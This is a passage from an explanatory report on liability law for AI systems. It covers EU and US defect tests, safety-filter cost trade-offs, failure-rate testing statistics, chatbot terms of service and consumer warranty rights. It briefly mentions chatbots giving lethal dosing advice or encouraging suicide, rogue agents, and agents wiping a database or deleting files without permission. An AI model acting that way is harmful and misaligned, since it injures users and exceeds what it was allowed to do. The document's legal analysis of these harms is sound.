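3. **Proving the defect.** The test is whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect. The court must presume a defect if a company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
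4. **Proving the link.** Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her illness if that kind of harm typically follows from that kind of defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes the rest. The companies can rebut each of these presumptions.
5. **Claiming the loss.** She can recover for her injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to private property or data.

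Step 3 would have changed the Toyota litigation, which depended on the plaintiffs' access to the source code. European claimants have traditionally had fewer ways than Americans to force an opponent to disclose documents, but under the directive a manufacturer that withheld its code would face a presumption that the car was defective.

The mushroom example also shows a gap, because according to the preamble, information is not a product, which excludes the content of e-books and media files. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2021. A newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A chatbot developer could argue that the chatbot's bad advice is information too. The better answer seems to be that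 the directive treats the AI system itself as the product, and bad advice is evidence that the system is unsafe. No court has yet decided this under the new rules.

The directive does not cover damage to the defective product itself, damage to property used only for work, purely financial loss, invasions of privacy, or discrimination. A job applicant whom an AI screening tool rejects because of her sex has no claim under it, and neither does an investor who loses savings by following a chatbot's advice.

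In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for some of those cases. It would have helped people suing under national rules on fault by giving them access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and by presuming in some cases that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People with those losses must rely on ordinary national law, without the help in obtaining and using evidence that an injured person now gets.

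### Bills in the United States

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue developers for defective design, failure to warn and breach of express warranty. The US attorney general, state attorneys general and injured individuals could all bring claims. A business that deploys somebody else's system would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill would also stop developers from waiving their liability by contract, and states could keep stronger protections.

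Vermont's H.792 addresses AI liability, and a September 2026 Senate proposal deals with rogue agents, meaning AI systems that take harmful actions their users did not intend. The current Congress and Vermont legislature both end in early January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses and needs a new sponsor to start again.

A federal statute like the AI LEAD Act would end the arguments about tangible goods and services in every state, including Ohio and Tennessee. But Congress cannot override the First Amendment, so a developer sued under the new law could still make the speech argument, claiming that the family's real complaint was about what the chatbot said.

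## When is a system that fails only some of the time defective?

Suppose ten thousand people ask a chatbot how much of a painkiller they can take with their other medicines. It answers 9,999 of them well and tells one woman she can take a dose that could kill her. All ten thousand used the same model, which was running exactly as its developer had released it.

Product liability law developed its idea of a defect from physical products. A cracked weld affects one car and not others, and an engineer can find it after the accident. A language model's flaw is a small chance of giving a bad answer, and every copy of the model has it. Chatbots usually pick each word partly at random, so the same question can get a sound answer one time and a dangerous one the next.

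Even if a court accepts that a chatbot is a product, it still has to decide whether one bad answer in ten thousand makes the chatbot defective. American courts have four main tests for this, and the EU's new directive has its own.

### Departure from the intended design

The test for a manufacturing defect is the easiest for an injured person to meet, because she only has to show that the product departed from its maker's design and needs no evidence about costs or alternatives. The test can apply to software, as when an interrupted download leaves one user with an incomplete copy, an example Nguyen (2026) gives in *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems*. But such cases are rare because computers copy software almost perfectly. Most defects in AI systems come from choices about training data, model structure and the like, which affect every copy.

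It is also unclear what counts as a trained model's design. An engineer's drawing gives the dimensions of a bolt, but the developer of a language model chooses the data and the training procedure, and training then sets billions of numbers that nobody specified. If those numbers are the design, every output conforms to it, including the fatal dose, but if the design is the behaviour the developer wanted, every harmful output departs from it.

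Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University who leads the American Law Institute's work on civil liability for AI, thinks current doctrine leads to the latter reading, with bad results. His July 2026 paper, *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, which the ALI Adviser summarises, concerns the institute's two main summaries of this area of law, the Second Restatement of Torts (1965) and the Third (1998). The Third defined manufacturing defects as departures from what the manufacturer manifestly intended and extended that definition to malfunctions.

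Defining a malfunction as a failure to do what the manufacturer intended works for an airbag. The manufacturer intends it to inflate in response to certain physical triggers, so if it does and the passenger is still hurt, it has not malfunctioned. Developers usually write AI safety measures as goals, however, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". The intended result is then safety itself, so every harm the measure was meant to prevent counts as a malfunction, even if nobody could have avoided it. Geistfeld calls the resulting strict liability a "perfection tax".

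Suppose two companies sell similar chatbots and only one adds a filter against dangerous medical advice. When the filter misses something, the injured user can claim that it malfunctioned. An injured user of the other chatbot must prove that leaving out a filter was a design defect, which is slower and less certain, so the company that added the filter is easier to sue.

Courts could avoid this result without a new theory. Engineers know that a filter will miss some cases, and they usually measure how many. A judge could treat that error rate as part of the design, so that only a worse rate, for instance after a faulty update, would depart from it. But the developer would then set its own standard by deciding which rate to accept, and anyone hurt by an error within that rate would have to rely on another test.

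### What ordinary users expect

Geistfeld proposes a version of the consumer expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. He argues that strict liability in the Second Restatement originally rested on a "tort warranty" against malfunctions that frustrate consumers' expectations. Unlike an ordinary warranty, it requires no contract with the maker and no notice, and the maker cannot disclaim it. A court would ask whether a safety filter had performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. Consumers who have been adequately warned do not expect a filter to catch everything, so a single miss would not automatically be a malfunction.

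Much then depends on what counts as an adequate warning. Users who read under the chat window that the chatbot can make mistakes do not learn how often it makes them or on which subjects. A notice that one answer in 50,000 about medicines is dangerous would be more honest, but it would not help anyone recognise that answer. Nguyen doubts that technical documentation and disclaimers mean much to non-experts. Australian law uses a similar test, and an appeal court there accepted, in a case against the drug company Merck, that failing to warn of a serious but rare risk can make a product defective.

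Nguyen has broader objections to the test. People often don't know how safely a complicated product should perform, which leaves judges to rely on their own impressions. When people do have expectations, advertising may have inflated them. Even if their expectations are accurate, courts may decide that users accepted a danger they knew about. Nguyen cites research that found the accident risk of autonomous vehicles to be 5.25 times higher at dawn or dusk. If that became common knowledge, a manufacturer might reduce its liability by publicising the weakness instead of fixing it.

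California limits the consumer expectations test for some of these reasons. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), its Supreme Court let plaintiffs prove a design defect through either consumer expectations or risk-utility. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), it limited the first test to cases where everyday experience is enough to show that a design has failed. Juries judge complex designs under risk-utility, with help from expert witnesses.

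A chatbot fits neither category well. Few products are more complex, but jurors don't need an expert to know that a chatbot should not encourage a teenager to kill himself. The choice of test matters in the suits against OpenAI in San Francisco because a company cannot defend against a consumer expectations claim by showing that its design does more good than harm.

### Pricing a safety filter

Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger without unacceptable drawbacks. Following the American scholar David Owen, Nguyen recommends that courts assess one proposed design change rather than whether chatbots in general are worth having. A court would weigh the number of accidents like the plaintiff's that the change would prevent against its monetary cost, any loss of usefulness and any new dangers.

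In a hypothetical example, a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 10,000 chats about medicines. A filter would cut this to 1 in 50,000 but would also block 2% of harmless requests. Over ten million chats, the filter would reduce dangerous replies from 1,000 to 200 and block about 200,000 harmless requests.

The cost estimates for both designs assume that one dangerous reply in 20 leads to an injury and that the average injury costs $100,000. A blocked request costs the user $2 in time and annoyance, and the filter costs one cent per chat to run. The last column adds a stricter filter that halves the remaining danger but blocks 10% of harmless requests.

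| Over ten million chats | No filter | Filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous replies | 1,000 | 200 | 100 |
| Injuries | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Cost of injuries | $5,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 0 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Cost of blocked requests | $0 | $400,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Cost of running the filter | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | $5,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $2,600,000 |

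On these figures, the chatbot without a filter is defective because spending $500,000 would have prevented $4 million of injuries. The chatbot with the ordinary filter is not defective, because the stricter filter would prevent another $500,000 of injuries but cost $1.6 million more.

The answer depends heavily on how much a refusal costs users. If the average were more than $19.50, the ordinary filter would no longer be worth having. The answer also depends on whether refusals cause injuries, since some of the people the filter turns away may need an answer urgently. If one refusal in 5,000 led to an injury, the filter would cause 40 injuries, as many as it prevents. A developer defending a chatbot without a filter would probably make these arguments, and may be the only one with the data to check them.

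The chatbot with the ordinary filter still injures ten people, who get nothing under the risk-utility test unless they can find a better design. Many scholars would make the developer pay them too. Another Geistfeld paper, according to its abstract on LexBlog, describes a common view that AI defects will ordinarily be infeasible to prove, so companies that sell AI should be strictly liable for the harm it causes. Geistfeld thinks the reasoning behind that view is biased towards its conclusion. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) also opposes strict liability for every AI harm, the legal standard for people who tame lions or use dynamite.

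In the example, strict liability would make the developer pay for the last ten injuries, which would give it a reason, worth up to $1 million, to look for a better filter. But the developer would also save $500,000 by switching to the stricter filter, whose refusals would cost users an extra $1.6 million. Unless enough users left for a competitor, the developer would block too much.

A plaintiff must also show that the alternative design would have prevented her own injury, usually on the standard of "more likely than not". The ordinary filter stops 800 of 1,000 dangerous replies, so there is an 80% chance that it would have stopped hers. If the best available filter stopped only 400, it would prevent 20 of the 50 injuries, but each victim would have only a 40% chance of being among those 20, and all 50 could lose on that evidence alone. With software, unlike with a car crash, an expert can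 get around this problem by running the plaintiff's own conversation through the filter hundreds of times.

In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) work through cases about cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education. They argue that an expert would still face serious difficulties of proof even if the defendant handed over its documents, training data and logs, because the systems learn correlations rather than causes, their reasoning is opaque, they respond unpredictably to new situations, and some keep learning after sale.

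These obstacles matter less when the plaintiff claims that the system should have had a filter. She compares the system's error rate with that of an alternative and does not need to know why the model went wrong. She does need an alternative with a measured error rate, and the developer often has one, such as an earlier model or a filter that it tested and left out. The developer's test records may therefore be more useful to her than the model.

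### When the product plainly does not work

Under the malfunction doctrine, a jury can infer a defect when a product plainly fails at its intended function, even if nobody can identify the flaw or say what a better design would have cost. The plaintiff usually has to rule out other likely causes, such as misuse. For a chatbot, those could include a user's prolonged effort to get around its safeguards.

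Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that many AI failures are of this simple kind. From a public database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, they kept 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which the technology's failure caused the harm. They sorted the causes into impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, breakdowns after release and false claims about what the system could do. For example, New York's transport authority continued with facial recognition after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%, and Idaho calculated disability assistance with a formula whose makers had thrown out two thirds of the records.

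Raji and colleagues argue that a product that does not work has no benefits to weigh against its harms, so a court should have little trouble finding it defective. They distinguish such products from those that fail only in unforeseeable corner cases, which no model can handle perfectly. Their evidence is a collection of failures, so it cannot show how often AI products fail in general, and it ends before today's chatbots appeared. Many of the people they describe lost public benefits, housing or their liberty but were not physically injured, and product liability would rarely help them.

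The distinction between a broken product and a corner case is still useful, but an overall failure rate does not show which one a plaintiff has encountered. Suppose 1,000 of the ten million chats concern one pair of drugs, and the chatbot gets that pair wrong every time. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the same as that of a chatbot whose 1,000 errors are scattered at random, but it fails everyone who asks about those two drugs.

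Raji and colleagues describe how Google's search engine, which used a language model that handled negation badly, answered a question about what to do during a seizure with a list of things *not* to do. Similarly, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses despite a good overall record.

Plaintiffs will therefore define the relevant uses narrowly and developers broadly. A sensible rule would count any group of uses that the developer could have identified and tested before release. Questions about a common pair of drugs would meet that standard, but an odd sequence of forty messages that no one had tried before probably would not.

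### How many tests it takes to prove a low failure rate

A developer that defends itself with a low failure rate has to show that the rate really is low. If the true rate is p, a single test passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose all n tests pass. The usual 95% upper bound is the highest p that would still give such a clean record 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

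p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a chatbot gives no dangerous replies in 1,000 tests, its rate of dangerous replies is probably below 1 in 333. At that rate, ten million chats could still contain 30,000 dangerous replies. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 tests without a dangerous reply.

A single failure in n tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the developer would need around 470,000 tests to support the same claim of 1 in 100,000. A system whose true rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 will fail about three times in 300,000 tests and has only a 5% chance of passing them all. In practice, then, a system's true failure rate has to be well below the rate its developer wants to prove.

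The formula also works only if the tests are independent and resemble real use, and the marker notices the bad answers. If 300,000 test questions are rewordings of the same thirty, the developer has run closer to thirty tests. If the marker misses half of the dangerous answers, the upper bound doubles. An update that changes the model's behaviour makes the earlier results less reliable, and the developer may have to repeat the tests.

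Running hundreds of thousands of tests on a chatbot is feasible because each test costs little. An injured user is much less able to measure the failure rate, since her case proves only that it is above zero. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure again, and the developer may have retired the version she used. The developer may also have logs of ten million real chats, which at that rate would contain about a thousand examples. The plaintiff's lawyers will want those logs more than any experiment of their own.

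Testing cannot guarantee that complex software has no faults, so it is hard to say when a developer has tested enough. Raji and colleagues describe the legal scholar Bryan Choi's answer, which borrows from car cases. Crashes are inevitable, so courts ask whether the car's design made the injuries worse. For a chatbot, a court could ask what the developer did to limit the harm from wrong answers it knew the chatbot would give, such as having a second system check every dose or showing a poison helpline number.

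### A safer fleet and a single crash

Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which Fortune reported in November, found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The figure is Waymo's own and depends on which human drivers count as comparable. The mileage is enough to compare injury crashes but gives much less information about deaths. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company's cars would have to drive 300 million miles without one to show that they did better.

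Taken at face value, the figure means that Waymo's cars had 18 injury crashes for every 100 that human drivers would have had. Another driver will have been at fault in some of the 18, but in others someone hurt by a Waymo may still be able to prove that the car was defective.

The fleet's record does not defeat her claim, because the risk-utility test compares the car with a better version of itself, not with a human driver. If a reasonable change to the software would have prevented the crash, the company cannot defend itself by pointing to crashes its cars avoided elsewhere. Fleet safety figures still matter when weighing the proposed change. If it would have made the cars brake more often and caused more rear-end collisions, those collisions count against the change.

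Some scholars would judge AI systems by their average performance instead. This suits a fleet in which every car runs the same software, and it would spare companies from paying for accidents that no design could prevent. But a company with an 82% advantage over human drivers could leave a known flaw in place for years without its cars counting as defective. The people its cars hurt would also be different from those human drivers would have hit.

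Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, suggests looking at the type of mistakes a system makes as well as how many there are. She asks whether a mistake was reasonable, and whether a human could understand it and work around it. In law, a reasonable person is more careful than an average one, who may occasionally text while driving. On this approach, a Waymo is not defective for hitting a child who runs out too late for anyone to stop, but passing a stopped school bus with a child in the road is a mistake that a careful driver would not make.

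A human standard may still be too lenient for a machine with better sensors and faster reactions. Fernández Llorca and colleagues cite a 1957 American case about a pedestrian who had crossed the road improperly. The court reasoned that a driver, however efficient, is not a mechanical robot able to avoid such an accident, which implies that the law might hold a robot to a higher standard.

Paying for individual crashes would not necessarily put a safer fleet out of business. Suppose human drivers and their insurers have to pay for 50 of their 100 injury crashes. A company that paid for all 18 of its own would still pay much less, assuming the injuries were about equally severe.

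### Article 7 of the new EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) has a single test for every kind of defect. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a correction in May having brought the start forward by a day. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people may rightly expect, or less safe than the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including:

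- how the maker presents the product, and how people can be expected to use it;
- the effect of any ability to keep learning after release;
- the effect of other products that people use with it;
- when the product left the maker's control;
- safety rules, recalls and other official action;
- the needs of the group it is meant for;
- for a product whose purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to do so.

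The preamble, as published by the Council of the European Union (2024), is stricter than Geistfeld on warnings. A maker cannot make a defective product safe by listing every conceivable side effect, because the standard is what the public at large is entitled to expect. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, such as a lapse of concentration or the way children behave. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. A claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult for her.

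The directive contains a milder form of Geistfeld's perfection tax. When a product exists to prevent damage, its failure to do so is one of several circumstances that bear on whether it is defective. The preamble's example is a smoke alarm. A chatbot is not such a product, but a content filter that one company sells to others might be, and a message it missed would then count against its maker.

European law is less clear on whether people are entitled to expect a product never to fail. Two English decisions under the old directive, which used a similar test, took different approaches. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Only a small share of blood was infected, and for part of the period no test could detect the virus. The court still found the infected blood defective, because the public expected blood to be clean. In *Wilkes v DePuy*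 (2017), a patient's artificial hip had broken, and the court found no defect. It reasoned that no medicine or device is free of risk and that judges must weigh a product's benefits against its dangers. Germany's highest civil court also weighed risk against utility in a 2009 case about misfiring airbags.

An infected bag of blood differs from the other bags, while the artificial hip that broke had the same design as the ones that held. A chatbot's dangerous answer resembles both, because the answer is unusual but every user has the same model. The directive does not say whether courts may weigh a product's risks against its utility, which Nguyen considers a missed opportunity. If they may not, even a developer using the best available filter could be liable for every dangerous answer.

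Under the preamble, a court should be able to find a product defective without examining it individually if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The drafters had life-sustaining medical devices in mind, but this could matter a great deal for AI because all users of a chatbot share one model. A first successful claim might make later ones much easier, provided that the court had located the defect in the model and not just in one answer.

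### Which version, and when

American courts generally judge a product as it was when it left the manufacturer. That date is easy to find for a car, but a chatbot that runs on its developer's computers never leaves, and the developer may change it every few weeks.

Suppose a developer releases a chatbot without a filter in March, a user is harmed in April, and the developer adds a filter in June. A court would look at the April version. Under the European Union's directive, the release of a better version does not by itself make an earlier one defective. American federal courts do not let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove a defect, though they may admit it to show that the repair was feasible if the company denies this. In California's state courts, where many of the suits against OpenAI are pending, the equivalent rule does not apply to strict liability claims, so lawyers bringing those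 claims can tell a jury about the June filter.

If an update in April had introduced the fault instead, the manufacturer could have escaped liability under the old European rules by proving that the defect had probably arisen after the product went on sale. Article 11 of the new directive removes that defence when the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control, or from a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. Being able to supply updates is enough to count as control. The directive does not oblige anyone to update a product, but a developer that learns of a dangerous flaw and leaves the old model running may have to pay for the harm.

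Developers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge available while they controlled the product. This will often be hard to prove for a rare failure. A fault that occurs once in 50,000 chats will probably appear in a test of 150,000 realistic ones, so the developer would have to explain why it did not find the fault. As long as the developer controls the product, it also has to keep up with new research on how models fail.

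Users can weaken their claims by ignoring updates, but only if they have something to install. Someone who uses a chatbot through a website always gets the current version. Models that people download and run themselves are a harder case, because the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

Australian law still judges a product at the time of supply. Nguyen would bring it closer to the European rule.

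### Who could have prevented the harm?

Economists analyze defects by asking who could have reduced the risk most cheaply and who knew about it. One such proposal would vary the standard by the source of the danger. Manufacturers would be strictly liable for production flaws and for serious hidden risks in ordinary use. Courts would judge design choices by weighing their risks against their benefits, since careful users can often prevent accidents too. Users would bear the risk of obvious dangers and of misuse that nobody could reasonably foresee.

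AI makes responsibility harder to divide because automation takes control away from users without giving all of it to developers, who cannot predict everything a model will do. But developers can still test, monitor and update the model, which users can't do. A patient who asks about a dose can't tell a good answer from a deadly one, which is a reason to hold the developer strictly liable. A lawyer who asks for precedents can look them up, so she should bear more of the loss if she files invented ones. A driver who uses Autopilot shares control with the software, and the Miami jury divided responsibility accordingly.

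In some cases the economic view gives a different answer from Geistfeld's test, under which an accurate warning lowers what people expect and so reduces the developer's liability. On the economic view, a warning should shift the loss only if it helps someone avoid the harm. Even a passenger who knows a driverless taxi's exact crash rate cannot take the wheel and can only decide not to ride. Economists count that choice, and they point out that strict liability builds the cost of accidents into the fare. The argument against strict liability is that a driverless taxi also prevents accidents that human drivers would have caused, and its maker may not be able to charge for all of that benefit. If the maker must pay for every injury, it may put too few taxis on the road.

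Nguyen proposes that Australia combine the existing tests. Courts would apply the consumer expectations test to simple products and to AI systems with clear technical or regulatory standards, and the risk-utility test to complex designs without settled standards. Breaking a mandatory standard would create a presumption of defect, which the manufacturer could rebut. Australian judges have already used standards in this way. For instance, an appeal court treated a ladder's failure to meet the national standard as strong evidence of a defect.

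Standards could specify how often a system may fail, which the other tests leave to a jury. For example, a regulator could require a medical chatbot to give fewer than one dangerous answer in 50,000 on a large set of realistic questions. The regulator would have to keep the questions secret so that developers could not train on them. A developer would then know before release whether its system complied.

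Regulators have been slow to write such rules, even for cars. Nguyen points to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 after its software failed to classify the pedestrian correctly. Arizona had no specific requirements for testing automated driving systems with an operator on board. Federal guidelines were voluntary and did not require thorough testing of different road situations.

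## Could a lemon law work for AI systems?

Unlike a car buyer, someone who pays $200 a month for an AI assistant receives no copy of the product and can stop paying at the end of any month, and the developer can change the product overnight. If the assistant gets worse, the subscriber's rights depend mainly on where she lives, and in the United States she has few.

### What an American subscriber can claim

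The Uniform Commercial Code's warranty rules cover sales of goods, and courts extended them to software when it still came on disks. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court treated such programs as goods, and many other courts have agreed. A chatbot subscriber gets only access to the developer's computers, which looks more like a service, and the Code's implied warranties do not cover services. In 1999 the Uniform Law Commission offered states a separate model law for software contracts, but only Virginia and Maryland adopted it. The Magnuson-Moss Act does not protect chatbot subscribers either, because it covers tangible products.

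Kingston (2018) concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* that an AI system comes with an implied warranty if it is a product. He also noted that someone who buys AI as part of a car is in a better position, because the software supplier's contract with the carmaker is unlikely to bind the buyer.

For a chatbot, the developer's own terms make most of this irrelevant in practice. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) provides ChatGPT "as is", disclaims every express and implied warranty, and does not promise that the service will be "uninterrupted, accurate or error free". Anthropic makes the same kind of disclaimer in its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for American users and extends it to actions its model Claude takes for the user, which "may not be error free or operate as you intended". Anthropic also reserves the right to change or withdraw the service "at any time without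 notice to you".

Both companies also cap what they will pay. OpenAI's limit is the fees from the previous 12 months or $100, whichever is greater, and Anthropic's is six months' fees or $100. A customer who has paid $200 a month for a year could therefore recover at most $2,400 from OpenAI or $1,200 from Anthropic, and a free user could recover at most $100. Both exclude indirect losses, such as a contract that a freelancer loses because the chatbot got a figure wrong.

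These terms are typical. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) compared the November 2025 consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. No company gave any assurance about performance, stability or accuracy, or defined the features customers were paying for. All six reserved the right to change the service without notice and made users responsible for what the chatbot produced. Paying customers accepted the same terms as free users.

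Pandit and colleagues conclude that either the services cannot reach a decent standard or the companies are avoiding their legal duties. A more mundane explanation is that software companies have disclaimed nearly everything for decades, and Pandit and colleagues concede that the practice is probably widespread.

Some claims survive the disclaimers. The Code treats a cap on damages for personal injury from consumer goods as presumptively unfair, and California law, which governs OpenAI's terms, does not let a contract excuse fraud or wilful injury. Consumer protection claims generally survive too. A specific advertising promise, such as that an agent completes 95% of its tasks, could count as an express warranty that small print cannot cancel. But OpenAI's terms include a clause making them the entire agreement, so the company could argue that the advertisement was never part of the contract.

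A subscriber with a good claim would usually have to take it to arbitration alone. OpenAI bars class actions and requires arbitration, except for claims in small claims court and for users who opt out within 30 days. It has also prepared for the kind of mass filings that lawyers threatened against Tesla. If 25 or more people with the same lawyers bring similar claims, the arbitration service groups them in batches of up to 50 and charges one set of fees per batch, so a thousand claimants would generate 20 sets of fees.

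### The EU's conformity rules

An EU consumer with the same subscription has rights that the developer cannot disclaim. *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), usually called the Digital Content Directive, has applied since January 2022 to digital content and services that consumers pay for. It also covers services that consumers get in exchange for personal data, if the company uses the data for more than running the service. Pandit and colleagues found that most chatbot companies train on conversations unless the user opts out, so many free users probably qualify.

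The directive does not mention AI. *AI regulation in B2C contracts for the supply of digital content* (Jacquemin, 2023) concludes that it should normally cover AI systems, whether the AI is one part of an app or, as with ChatGPT, the product itself. The directive excludes healthcare, gambling and financial services, and Jacquemin warns that the separate rules for those sectors may protect consumers less.

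A service must meet both the contract and an objective standard. Under the objective standard, it must be fit for the purposes people normally use such services for, match any trial version, and have the qualities that are normal for its type and that a consumer can reasonably expect. Public statements, including advertising, count towards that expectation unless the company shows that it could not have known of the statement, that it had corrected it in time, or that the statement could not have influenced the purchase. Here the company has the burden of proof, whereas the Tesla owners in the Ninth Circuit lost because they had to show that buyers had seen the claim.

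A company and a customer can agree to a lower standard only if the company tells her specifically which quality is missing and she accepts that expressly and separately. A single click to accept a long page of terms that includes a general warning that AI makes mistakes probably does not qualify.

A subscription service must stay up to standard throughout the subscription, and the company must supply the updates this requires. If the customer complains of a fault during that time, the company must prove that the service conformed. Putting the burden of proof on the company suits AI well because the developer holds the logs.

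The customer's first remedy is a free repair, which the company must make within a reasonable time. If one attempt fails, or the fault is serious enough, she can choose between a proportionate price reduction and ending the contract. She cannot end the contract if the company proves that the fault is minor. If she does end it, the company must refund within 14 days what she paid for the period when the service fell short, plus anything she paid in advance. Depending on the country, public authorities and consumer organisations may also be able to enforce these rules, which matters because few people will go to court over €20 a month.

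Separate rules apply when a company changes the service for its own reasons. The contract must give a valid reason for the change, and the company must tell customers about it clearly. A customer can leave within 30 days if the change makes the service more than slightly worse for her, unless the company lets her keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still meets the standard. Pandit and colleagues argue that clauses allowing changes without notice may also be unfair under an older EU directive on contract terms. They did not examine the companies' marketing, and only a court or authority could decide whether the clauses are unfair.

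The directive's main weakness for AI is its reliance on what is "normal". If every chatbot occasionally invents a legal citation, a customer may have no right to expect a chatbot that doesn't. The standard should rise as the technology improves, but because it follows the market, it will rarely push developers beyond what their competitors already do.

### Britain, Singapore and India

Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires digital content that a consumer pays for to be of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described. Safety is one of the listed aspects of quality. The customer can ask for a repair or replacement and, if that fails, a price reduction of up to the whole price. If the content damages the customer's device or other files, and reasonable care would have prevented the damage, the company must repair it or pay compensation. This could help someone whose AI agent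 deletes a folder of photographs.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for British customers show the effect of this law. They came into force on the same day as the American version and also contain an "as is" clause, but in them Anthropic acknowledges that paying subscribers keep their rights to satisfactory quality, fitness and accurate description. Anthropic also accepts liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and offers a partial refund to subscribers who leave after a material change. It caps its liability for other losses at six months' fees or £100.

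Singapore's lemon law, in force since 2012, is broader than America's in one way, because it covers all kinds of consumer goods, including second-hand ones. It does not cover services, so it applies to a robot vacuum cleaner that navigates badly but probably not to a chatbot subscription.

India's Consumer Protection Act 2019 lets consumers complain about a deficiency in a service, meaning any fault or imperfection, but excludes free services. Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, think the Act could cover a chatbot that misinforms a customer about a refund policy, or a coding agent that wipes a database without permission. They had seen no AI-related consumer cases in Indian courts by August 2026, and suggest that consumers do not know their rights and that the authorities lack technical staff.

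### Proposals for AI warranties

Nobody appears to have published a lemon law for AI systems. The closest precedent is Ralph Nader's *Lemon Laws for Computers*, an undated column from about 25 years ago, around the time of the US antitrust case against Microsoft. It presented a model state law for computers and software, which would have required sellers to correct any defect that substantially impaired a computer's use or market value in its first two years. If the seller could not or would not do so, the buyer could choose a refund or a replacement. No state seems to have passed the model law. Nader also complained that software vendors promised almost nothing in their contracts and limited the remedies for breaking even those promises, which describes today's AI terms well.

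Recent proposals deal with warranties but lack the lemon law's sequence of repair and refund. *Fixing the Galactic Disclaimer Problem in AI Warranties* (Stanford Law School, 2024), a short essay, proposes that the law require developers to warrant eight qualities, including accuracy, safety, explainability and ethics. A court could measure accuracy against a numerical standard, but it is hard to say what would breach a warranty of ethics.

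The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from Durbin and Hawley, would treat any material, positive statement or promise about an AI system as an express warranty. A developer that broke one would owe compensation even for financial injury, which ordinary product liability excludes. The bill would also ban liability waivers, removing much of the protection OpenAI and Anthropic now rely on, but its express warranty rule would not cover developers that made no such statements or promises.

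The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill in July on contracts between businesses. The bill would void clauses that shift liability from the developers of frontier models (the most capable AI models) to the companies that use them.

Companies can also offer guarantees voluntarily. Cloud providers already promise business customers a certain percentage of uptime and credit part of the bill when they miss it. Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, advises AI companies that offer guarantees to charge nothing extra for them and to keep the coverage close to the product's price, because a guarantee that covers much larger losses starts to resemble insurance, which states regulate.

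### An agent that gets worse

The following example is therefore a construction, which applies California's lemon law for cars to a subscription.

A developer sells an office agent for $200 a month and promises in writing that it will complete 95% of routine tasks, such as entering invoices and arranging meetings. A bookkeeper subscribes on 1 January. On 1 April an update cuts the rate to 80%, and she reports it that day. The developer tries one fix each in April, May and June, but none works. She cancels on 30 June, having paid $1,200.

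Her claim has to start with a warranted level of performance. A car buyer rarely needs a number, since everyone knows that a car should brake. An agent that fails one task in twenty may be working as promised, so the warranty has to specify an acceptable failure rate, the tasks it covers and who judges whether a task is complete. The developer's test tasks may be easier than hers, so a fairer baseline would be the agent's record on her work before the update, which the developer could retrieve from its logs.

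A fall this large is easy to prove. If she checks 50 tasks and 10 have failed, chance is an unlikely explanation, because an agent with a true success rate of 95% would do that badly in only about one in 6,300 such samples. Nobody could detect a fall from 95% to 93% from her records alone, because it would raise the expected number of failures in 50 tasks only from 2.5 to 3.5.

If a lemon law for AI covered only developers that state a rate, a company that promised 95% could face claims it would have avoided by promising nothing, so cautious developers would make no promise. The law would need a minimum standard that covers those developers too, as the EU's directive has.

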